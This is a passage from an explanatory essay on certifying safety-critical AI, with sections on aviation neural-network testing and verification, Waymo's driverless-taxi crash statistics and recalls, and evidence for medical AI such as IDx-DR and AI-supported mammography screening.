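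This is the most complete envelope claim for a network that this part of aviation has published in detail, but it does not limit how often large errors may occur. A mean can hide them, since a network that was off by 1.75% on 199 takeoffs and by 30% on the next would still average about 1.9%. The second requirement penalises large errors more heavily, but it is also an average. For a terrain warning, a useful claim would define a dangerous error and limit how often one may occur, and the number of samples needed would then follow the 3/n rule. The calculation also assumes that future takeoffs resemble the test set.

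### Covering the ODD with tests

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD. Engineers can check one or two parameters by plotting the data and looking for gaps, but with more parameters the number of combinations grows too fast for this to work. If the helicopter engineers divided each of their 14 parameters into just ten ranges, there would be 100 trillion possible combinations for a single instant of flight. Most of these are physically impossible or irrelevant, but someone has to identify them.

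Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, try this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 ranges gives 55,296,000 combinations, which the researchers call bins.

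They reduce the number of bins in two stages. First, they hold the other aircraft in level flight and ignore the previous advice, which leaves 192,000 bins. Then they remove cases in which the aircraft cannot physically come dangerously close or are already moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416. For example, if the vertical gap can close at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft 1,000 feet higher and ten seconds away is not a danger, because the gap can shrink by only 533 feet. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining bins, or 2.6%.

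The low figure shows how little a large dataset may cover when most of it repeats similar situations. It isn't evidence against VerticalCAS, because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The method also lists the empty bins, which engineers can turn into new tests.

The reductions need as much scrutiny as the tests. The first stage removed more than 99% of the original bins, which is justified only if the other aircraft flies level. A climbing intruder would be outside the tested ODD. Leaving out diverging aircraft assumes they will keep diverging, but bad advice from the network could turn them back towards each other. Boeing's analysis of MCAS was wrong because it relied on an untested assumption of this kind.

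Full coverage would not yield a failure rate. Stefani and colleagues count a bin as covered once it contains a single test, whether or not the network gave good advice, and they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Every bin also counts equally, however rarely its conditions occur in flight. To estimate a failure rate, testers must sample situations in proportion to their frequency, as Wiesbrock proposed for trains. Developers need coverage tests as well, because sampling by frequency can miss rare dangers.

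### Proving what a network will do

A mathematical proof can cover a whole bin, including the conditions that tests inside it leave unchecked. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and both aircraft's speeds) and scores five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

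*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks. One was that the network tested always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The proof holds for every input within the exact numerical ranges that define "near" and "from the left".

Reluplex tries to prove a property by searching for a counterexample, an input that violates it. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, and each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once it is fixed which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve to look for a counterexample. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible patterns, about 10^90, which is far too many to check one at a time. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, which lets it rule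 out huge groups of patterns at once. If it rules out all of them, no counterexample exists. It found a counterexample to at least one of the desired properties.

Two aircraft can still collide even if each instruction they receive is correct. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, traced every way an encounter could develop under a network's advice. They proved that simplified systems were safe as long as the aircraft responded within set limits, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened those limits. Such a proof depends on its assumptions about pilots and aircraft, which have to be tested.

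Larger networks usually need methods that take less computation but give less precise answers. One of them passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron calculates 2x − y, and x and y each lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 2. But if x and y are always equal, the true range is only 0 to 1. The method ignores such links between values, so its ranges tend to widen with every layer until they are too wide to prove anything useful. Valot and colleagues use it for the modest purpose of proving that no number inside their network can overflow the space the computer reserves for it. They also altered the network's design to keep its internal values within fixed limits.

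Refined versions of these methods have handled image networks with millions of parameters. They usually prove only narrow properties, for instance that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will alter the network's answer. Stefani and colleagues found in 2026 that exact methods still often struggle with deep networks. Better tools may remove that obstacle, but the engineers would still need a property to prove. "Near and approaching from the left" can be written as ranges of distance and angle, but nobody has a formula that is true of every image containing a runway and false of all others, which is why engineers train a network for the task.

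### Detecting the boundary in flight

The helicopter's validity rules are simple because the ODD consists of ranges on measured quantities. But these ranges can admit combinations that never occurred in the data, such as high speed with very low engine power. Valot and colleagues plan a second monitor for unusual combinations but have not built it. It would learn from unlabelled data, a type of learning ED-324 does not currently cover.

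Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, draw the boundary from recorded operations instead. They give each recorded condition a score that is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition x gets a combined score from all the recorded points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If two recorded points give a condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Conditions that score above a chosen threshold are inside the ODD. The boundary can exclude gaps in the data. In one trial, the researchers removed a region from the collision-avoidance data and measured how many points in that region each method wrongly accepted. The smallest convex shape around the remaining data accepted 55% of them, and the new method accepted 4%.

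For two collision-avoidance systems, more than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. At the recommended threshold, however, it accepted only 59% of the ODD's test points for one system and 46% for the other, because the recordings contained no data from large parts of the ODD. Rejecting conditions without data is the right kind of mistake for a safety monitor. The more serious limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the boundary is based on the amount of data, which doesn't establish that operation is safe. If crews often flew in a condition that the network handled badly, that condition would be well inside the boundary. Engineers would still have to add evidence of the network's performance to turn the ODD into an envelope.

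The boundary is harder to define for networks that use cameras. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in an image taken during landing. Its operational design domain requires a marked and fully visible runway, clear daylight, and an aircraft inside a cone that starts three nautical miles out, with limits on its angles. Satellite positioning and motion sensors can check whether the aircraft is inside the cone, but they can't detect a smeared lens, glare or a patch of fog, and two images taken from the same point can look completely different. Software can easily measure properties of the image itself, such as brightness, but no brightness value separates clear weather from fog.

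The training data showed the same mismatch. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic images made for this task fell inside the cone. The dataset also lacked the weather information needed to check the rest of the ODD.

Dario and colleagues combine three monitors. The first checks the cone. The second measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects images whose values are extreme compared with those of the training images. The third checks the network's internal activity and rejects images that produce patterns unlike those that accompanied correct answers. Without monitors, the network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. With all three, undetected errors fell to 10.5% of the images. But for another 31.1% of the images, the monitors rejected a correct answer.

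The monitors halved the undetected errors, but much of that reduction came simply from rejecting about 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have reduced the undetected errors to about 12%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted. The third monitor was the most selective when used alone, as 38% of its rejections were real errors, compared with 22% for the cone check.

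The second monitor did much better on images that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and the monitor caught every failure. But under a subtler form of damage, a medium "frosted glass" blur, the network failed on 39% of images, and the monitor missed failures on 33% of images. The network was small, and the experiment was meant to compare kinds of monitor rather than produce a usable landing system. Dario and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate is still too high for safety-critical use.

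### A check ride for a model

To license a human pilot, an examiner asks questions, watches the candidate fly a set of manoeuvres and decides whether they pass. This practical test, called a check ride, doesn't require test data covering the pilot's whole operational design domain (ODD) or mathematical proofs about the pilot's brain. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, proposed in *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* (2019) that regulators borrow from it. The approach is attractive because it needs no access to the inside of the model, it tests the whole job rather than one component, and aviation already relies on it to protect passengers' lives.

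A check ride, though, is a very small sample of a pilot's behaviour. A candidate who performs 30 manoeuvres without a mistake has, by the formula behind the 3/n rule, ruled out only failure rates above about 9.5%. No airline would accept a failure rate close to that limit, but the examiner can pass the candidate because the 30 manoeuvres are a small part of the evidence. People know from experience with other people that someone who can land in a crosswind and talk sensibly about fuel will also recognise a runway through a slightly dirty windscreen, so the examiner does not need to check. The evidence also includes logged hours, medical examinations and regular retests.

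Unlike with a human candidate, an examiner can't presume that a model that does well in test conditions will also do well in others. The mildest noise in the experiment raised the runway detector's error rate from 20% to 32%, and the heaviest raised it to 82%. Experience with human candidates would not have led an examiner who tested the detector only on clean images to expect this. The FAA's roadmap warns against treating AI as if it were a person. Giving a model a check ride does that, though this is easy to miss because the exam looks like a plain test of performance.

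A model can take a much longer exam than a human pilot. A simulator can put it through a million landings, and a pass counts for every identical copy, while each human has to pass separately. But the landings are informative only if the simulator is faithful and someone has chosen the right mixture of weather, runways and faults. The examiners would then be defining an operational design domain (ODD), sampling from it and counting failures, which is the work that the check ride was supposed to avoid. A gap in the exam would also affect every copy at once.

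Regulators could try to establish whether passing a short exam predicts how a model will perform on tasks the exam left out. They could examine many models, test them afterwards on such tasks, and measure how well a pass predicted the results. If the prediction held across models built in different ways, a pass would start to count as evidence of wider competence. The record would have to be long, however, because a short run of successes is weak evidence, as Littlewood and Strigini found for software projects, and a new training method could make the exam less predictive without warning.

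## Driverless taxis

Aviation regulators are still working out how to approve neural networks, but neural networks already drive cars on city streets with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers this way in 15 US metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas for which it publishes crash data. Waymo keeps its cars within an operational design domain (ODD), compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, and extends the ODD in steps.

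### Where the cars may drive

Waymo's ODD mainly specifies the area, the type of road and the weather. California first let Waymo charge for rides in 2021, with a safety driver aboard. The permit covered parts of two counties, roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, and weather that included rain and light fog. Waymo has since removed the safety driver, added cities and, in November 2025, opened freeway rides to the public.

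The service area is the easiest limit to enforce. According to Waymo's public safety report, passengers cannot choose a destination outside the mapped area, and the software will not plan a route through unmapped streets. The map also identifies freeways, so Waymo can remove them from every car's routes at once. The car uses its sensors to check for sudden weather changes, such as a snowstorm. If conditions become unsuitable, it should stop safely and wait, which engineers call reaching a "minimal risk condition". When the software has difficulty interpreting a scene, the car can request information from a remote worker, but the software keeps driving.

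"Light fog" is an imprecise operating limit. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, set measurable limits for an automated parking system. They grade fog by visibility, with the worst grade below 60 metres, and count rain as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour. Their software compares sensor readings with these grades as the car moves and estimates how far to trust the car's object detector. These limits would still miss some of the conditions that have caused problems for Waymo, such as a flooded lane or a row of cones across a freeway. Maps show such hazards in advance only if someone reports them, so the car has to recognise them itself.

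### The 275-million-mile calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than people do. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula behind the 3/n rule, the distance without a death that gives 95% confidence is

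n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's much larger fleet was driving more than four million miles a week early in 2026, by Waymo's count, and at that pace it passed 275 million miles within days of the June total.

Waymo has not passed the test, because its record includes a death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. Waymo's car did nothing to cause the crash, but the death counts because the national death rate also includes deaths regardless of blame. With one death in the record, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million. Even a fleet whose true death rate was a fifth of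 the human one would have only a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

The national rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo, because it includes rural roads and freeways as well as city streets. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths in the places where it operates. It offers indirect evidence from a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided every collision when Waymo's software replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation covers only crashes that human drivers had, and a driverless car might have different ones.

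### Comparison with human drivers

The case is much stronger for injuries, which are more common than deaths. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which imply the counts below. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for small counts, and treat the human crash rate as known.

| Crash outcome, through June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
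|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Local figures matter because the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure in the last row. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

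In 2025, Waymo's researchers published the method and the results for the first 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The newer totals come from the company itself. Most of the underlying crash reports are public because federal rules require them, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

The precision of this comparison depends on how many miles Waymo has driven and how large the difference is, not on its tiny share of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. Trips with nobody in the car probably explain little of the fall in injury crashes, because airbag crashes fell by as much and an airbag can inflate in an empty car. It is harder to say whether the average driver is the right standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone because nobody knows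 how many miles they drive. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the age of cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

The comparison leaves out freeways, because Waymo had driven too little on them for a statistical result, and snow, because little falls in the five areas. Waymo therefore has good evidence that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets it has measured, but much less evidence about the conditions it has added most recently.

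### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while the bus was still waiting. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, explains the fault. The cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and some cars then wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus.

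Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. It installed a correction between November 5 and 17 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The recall required no garage visits because Waymo owns the cars and updates them remotely. The company believed the new software handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November after Waymo said it had updated the cars.

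The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, which would have narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) until the software was reliable. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA asked whether the company would comply (Topka, 2025). Violations continued into the new year, and the NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin from January 12 and 14, 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, since most of the violations came after it.

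These failures happened inside the envelope. The cars were on mapped streets that Waymo had approved, and waiting for buses is something every city driver has to do. Waymo's filing gives the number of violations but not the number of times its cars waited correctly. Without that second number, outsiders can't calculate how often the software fails, even if they know the cars have driven millions of ordinary miles.

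A different incident near a school raises the question of which human driver should be the standard. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation and noted that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That comparison starts when the child comes into view, but a careful driver might have slowed down earlier, on seeing children and double-parked cars outside a school.

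### The power cut and the flood

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service until the next day. It later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote workers to confirm that they may go, and so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind.

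The operational envelope for these taxis was badly drawn because it did not specify how many cars in the fleet could request remote help at once. Each car could handle a traffic signal that had lost power, and remote help worked when a few cars needed it. Testing one car at a time would not have exposed the problem, which is the same one that arises when two aircraft pumps share a power supply. Stopping is also a poor fallback when a hundred cars do it together in a city where emergency vehicles need to get through.

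On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept going instead of avoiding it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy for all 3,791 vehicles as a change to their "approved scope of operation". On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and altered maps to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it continued to develop a permanent repair.

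### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On April 11 and 19, 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones a total of six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed its procedures and then resumed. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo traced the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25.

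The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to pass police who were slowing freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. From November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere and issued a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

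Excluding construction zones from the operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if the car can tell when it has entered one. Freeways have construction zones, so before including freeways in the ODD, Waymo needed to show, among other things, that its cars could reliably detect closed lanes. By that standard, the freeway part of the envelope was wider than the evidence supported, and the system then failed inside it.

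Waymo issued a second recall at the same time, covering intersections where police direct traffic. Claims Journal reported that a car had followed an officer's directions, then something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the software update for this recall on November 6.

### What a better average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that fewer crashes on average do not make a driverless car acceptably safe. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen say that developers must also avoid moving risk onto vulnerable people and avoid driving that would count as negligent in a human. A company could prevent many drunk-driving crashes and still introduce a new danger to children getting off a bus. Those children could reasonably object, since they would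 not be the people it saved.

Waymo's breakdown by type of crash shows no sign that it has shifted risk onto people outside the car in general. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The improvement was smaller for some other types of crash. Waymo had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and for head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the difference between 9 and an expected 13 could be chance. Risks to children near school buses and workers in closed lanes are too small a part of the total to show up in these figures. Nobody was hit in the school bus and closed-lane incidents, so Waymo's crash statistics would be the same if the cars had behaved perfectly.

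A flaw in shared software also causes the same error across the fleet, as when seven cars entered freeway construction on a single day. When a person drives past a school bus, the error is limited to that driver.

Koopman also objects that each software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Waymo found, for example, that the school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release. Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they measure the effect of features such as automatic braking. It also says that recent miles make up most of its total and that it assesses every release separately before use. The first argument is a sound defence of the average. More than 100 million of the miles came after the company's 170-million-mile report, and the reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 95%. There is therefore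 no sign that updates have made the cars worse overall, though this does not show that the latest release is safe in every situation.

The mileage needed to test a single software version depends on the outcome measured. For deaths, one version would need about 69 weeks at four million miles a week to complete Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months. Serious injuries are a more practical measure. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's streets, so 14 million miles without one would show that a version was no worse than people on this measure. The fleet covers that distance in less than a month. Waymo could publish such figures for each major release, which would answer much of Koopman's objection for common dangers but very little of it for rare ones.

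### Widening the ODD in stages

Waymo usually begins in a new city with a specialist at the wheel, then sends out cars without one, then carries only its employees, and finally opens the service to the public. It follows similar steps for new roads and vehicles. In 2026, Waymo described driverless tests on Dallas freeways as the last step before public rides there, and it began driving a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist aboard.

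This approach has advantages over trying to prove everything in advance. The company starts with few cars in a new place, so a bad surprise does limited harm, and it collects data from actual use instead of guessing the mix of conditions. Human drivers on the same streets provide a standard that the public can understand. Waymo can also shrink the ODD within hours, as it did after the flood, whereas the 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after its first crash.

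But the evidence from one stage does not automatically cover the next. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to run driverless cars in Denver, where it snows regularly in winter, but it had driven almost none of its 271 million measured miles in snow. The freeway episode also shows that a long trial can miss a hazard, such as lanes closed at night, that a small fleet rarely meets but a large one meets every week. Waymo therefore has to search for dangerous situations at each stage, because if it waits for miles to accumulate, the public will often encounter them first.

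Moving to the next stage also requires a test that the company can fail. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that California's freeway ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. This limit is capability-based, but the word "effective" leaves the DMV to decide how much evidence is enough. The DMV could instead ask Waymo to show that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes they meet. Waymo would need about 3,000 varied closures without an entry, on the software it planned to release. It could collect them with a specialist ready to brake, provided that it counted every time the specialist had to step in as a failure.

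## Medical AI, from an approved device to a general chatbot

Waymo extends its service to new roads and weather while its cars are already carrying passengers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, generally wants evidence before a medical device reaches patients, and it authorises each device for a stated purpose. For an automated eye test called IDx-DR, this process produced one of the most complete envelope claims of any AI system. The chatbots that millions of people now ask about their symptoms have no comparable claim. Utah is trying something in between, an envelope around an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions.

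### One disease and one camera

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Staff at a family practice can photograph a patient's eyes, and the IDx-DR software reports within seconds whether the patient needs a specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images, the first such authorisation for an AI system in any field of medicine. A mistake can lead to blindness rather than death, but the FDA's approach would also suit more dangerous uses.

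The FDA limits a device through its intended use, a statement of what the device is for and which patients it covers. The agency's decision on IDx-DR, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, allows the device to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. It must use photographs from one camera, the Topcon NW400. The warnings exclude glaucoma and every other disease.

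The decision also covers what staff should do with each result. They refer a patient with detected disease to an eye specialist and advise a patient without it to come back later for another test. If the software gives no result, they must retest or refer the patient, because someone whose eyes remain unreadable even after drops to widen the pupils may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy.

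A separate algorithm acts as a runtime monitor, checking focus, colour, exposure and field of view before the diagnostic software runs. It can't check whether the patient already has a diagnosis of retinopathy, so that part of the envelope depends on staff asking.

### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at ten US primary-care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took a second, more detailed set of images of each patient, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but a separate firm locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx away from the system and the results until the data were final.

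The trial measured sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the test clears. After discussions with the FDA, the researchers set goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%).

Both results beat the goals, but the trial did not prove that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The statistically adjusted sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. The formal test used lower thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, which IDx-DR demonstrably exceeded. IDx-DR also caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but by the formula behind the 3/n rule, that sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of 17%.

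The software could not read the images of 33 of the 852 patients the Wisconsin centre had graded (3.9%). Ten of those 33 had the disease. They count as safe only if the clinic sends them to a specialist. Another 40 patients had no usable grade from the centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that even if IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the threshold.

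Missing one diseased patient in eight is easier to defend here than in an aircraft system, where such a failure rate would be unacceptable. The disease usually progresses slowly, the patient should be tested again, and many patients would otherwise get no examination. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye specialists examining eyes by hand found between 33% and 73% of cases. The acceptable failure rate depends on retesting, because a missed case does more harm if the patient takes a clear result as permanent.

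### IDx-DR outside the trial

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87% partly to the novice photographers and partly to a stricter reference standard, which used images covering more than twice as much of the retina as those the software analyzed.

The choice of standard can greatly change measured performance, even when the software stays the same. A Dutch study, summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, compared IDx-DR with three retinal specialists. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% when the specialists used one grading scheme and 68% when they used another. A claim that it "detects 91% of cases" is therefore incomplete without the grading scheme.

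Hospitals can also depart from the tested procedure. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, followed 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63.4% received a result. Staff could not get a full set of images for 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of the remaining 26.1%. The researchers did not dilate patients' pupils or retake rejected images because they wanted a quick procedure that needed no eye doctor.

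In the American trial, 64.7% of patients had usable photographs at the first attempt, close to the German figure. Repeat photographs and eye drops raised the American total to 96%. The comparison is rough because the patients differed, but it suggests that those two steps in the instructions account for much of the device's coverage. The German study also went outside the US intended use by including children, people already treated for retinopathy, and some images from a different camera.

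The third of patients without a result were over 60 on average, while those with a result were 46. Staff failed to get full images from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with about one in ten patients overall. IDx-DR identified 94.4% of severe cases among patients with readable images, but that figure leaves out many of the people most likely to need treatment. It would therefore be dangerous for a clinic to assume that a patient without a result is probably fine.

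Operator skill was another condition of use. The software rejected 47% of one medical student's image sets on the first day and none by the fourth day. After a break of more than six months, it rejected 19%.

A screening test prevents blindness only if patients act on the result. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports an American comparison in which 35.5% of patients screened with IDx-DR had a follow-up within three months, compared with 12% of other patients. The comparison was not randomized, so differences between the clinics or the patients may explain some of the gap. Although the device has 87% sensitivity, a much smaller share of patients with diabetic eye disease reach a specialist.

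### Counting cancers

IDx-DR's trial measured agreement with expert graders. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening went further and tracked which women later developed cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's count of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some of these tumours were visible on the earlier scan and others grew afterwards. If AI made radiologists miss more tumours, the number of interval cancers should rise.

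The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reported that between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

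The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93 (HealthDay, 2026). With counts this small, the true rate with AI could be from about 35% lower to nearly 20% higher than without it. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

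Other results were clearer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results from the same trial, which showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work.

This is better evidence than most medical AI has, because the researchers compared entire workflows and assigned the groups at random. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the result applies to AI used with radiologists and doesn't support removing them entirely. The trial also took almost five years from the first patient to the final publication. It tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), so a hospital that buys a later version needs some reason to think the result still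 applies.

### Approving updates in advance

IDx-DR's 2018 authorisation included a protocol for deciding which software changes were large enough to need a new FDA review. The company went back to the FDA in 2021 and 2022. It tested the 2022 version on images saved from the original trial, and Innolitics reports 87.7% sensitivity and 90.1% specificity in 850 patients.

Reusing the images is quick and isolates the effect of the software. But it can't show whether patients or clinics have changed since 2017. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries twenty versions on the same 850 patients and submits the best one, its score will be partly due to luck, even if the software never trained on those images.

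A 2022 change in the law lets the FDA approve some updates before they exist. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. In its final guidance of December 2024, the agency asked for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol has to include the test data, the performance measures and the results that the new version must reach. If the new version reaches them, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the company wants a change that the plan doesn't cover, the ordinary rules apply.

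Suppose IDx-DR's maker wanted to add a second camera. Its plan might require photographing 1,000 new patients with both cameras, and sensitivity no more than two percentage points lower with the new camera. The company and the FDA would agree on those numbers before anyone saw a result. EASA's appeal to "experience" and California's demand for "effective" corrective action include no such numbers agreed in advance.

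The plan works for changes that a manufacturer can foresee and test against a fixed task, and the device must keep its intended use. Replacing the whole language model behind a chatbot may change its answers to almost any question, so it is hard to write a protocol for that change unless somebody first limits the range of questions.

### Grading medical conversations

Developers of general models usually rely on benchmarks. Medical benchmarks used to consist mostly of multiple-choice exam questions, which are easy to mark but unlike anything a patient would type. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a more realistic medical benchmark, *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues).

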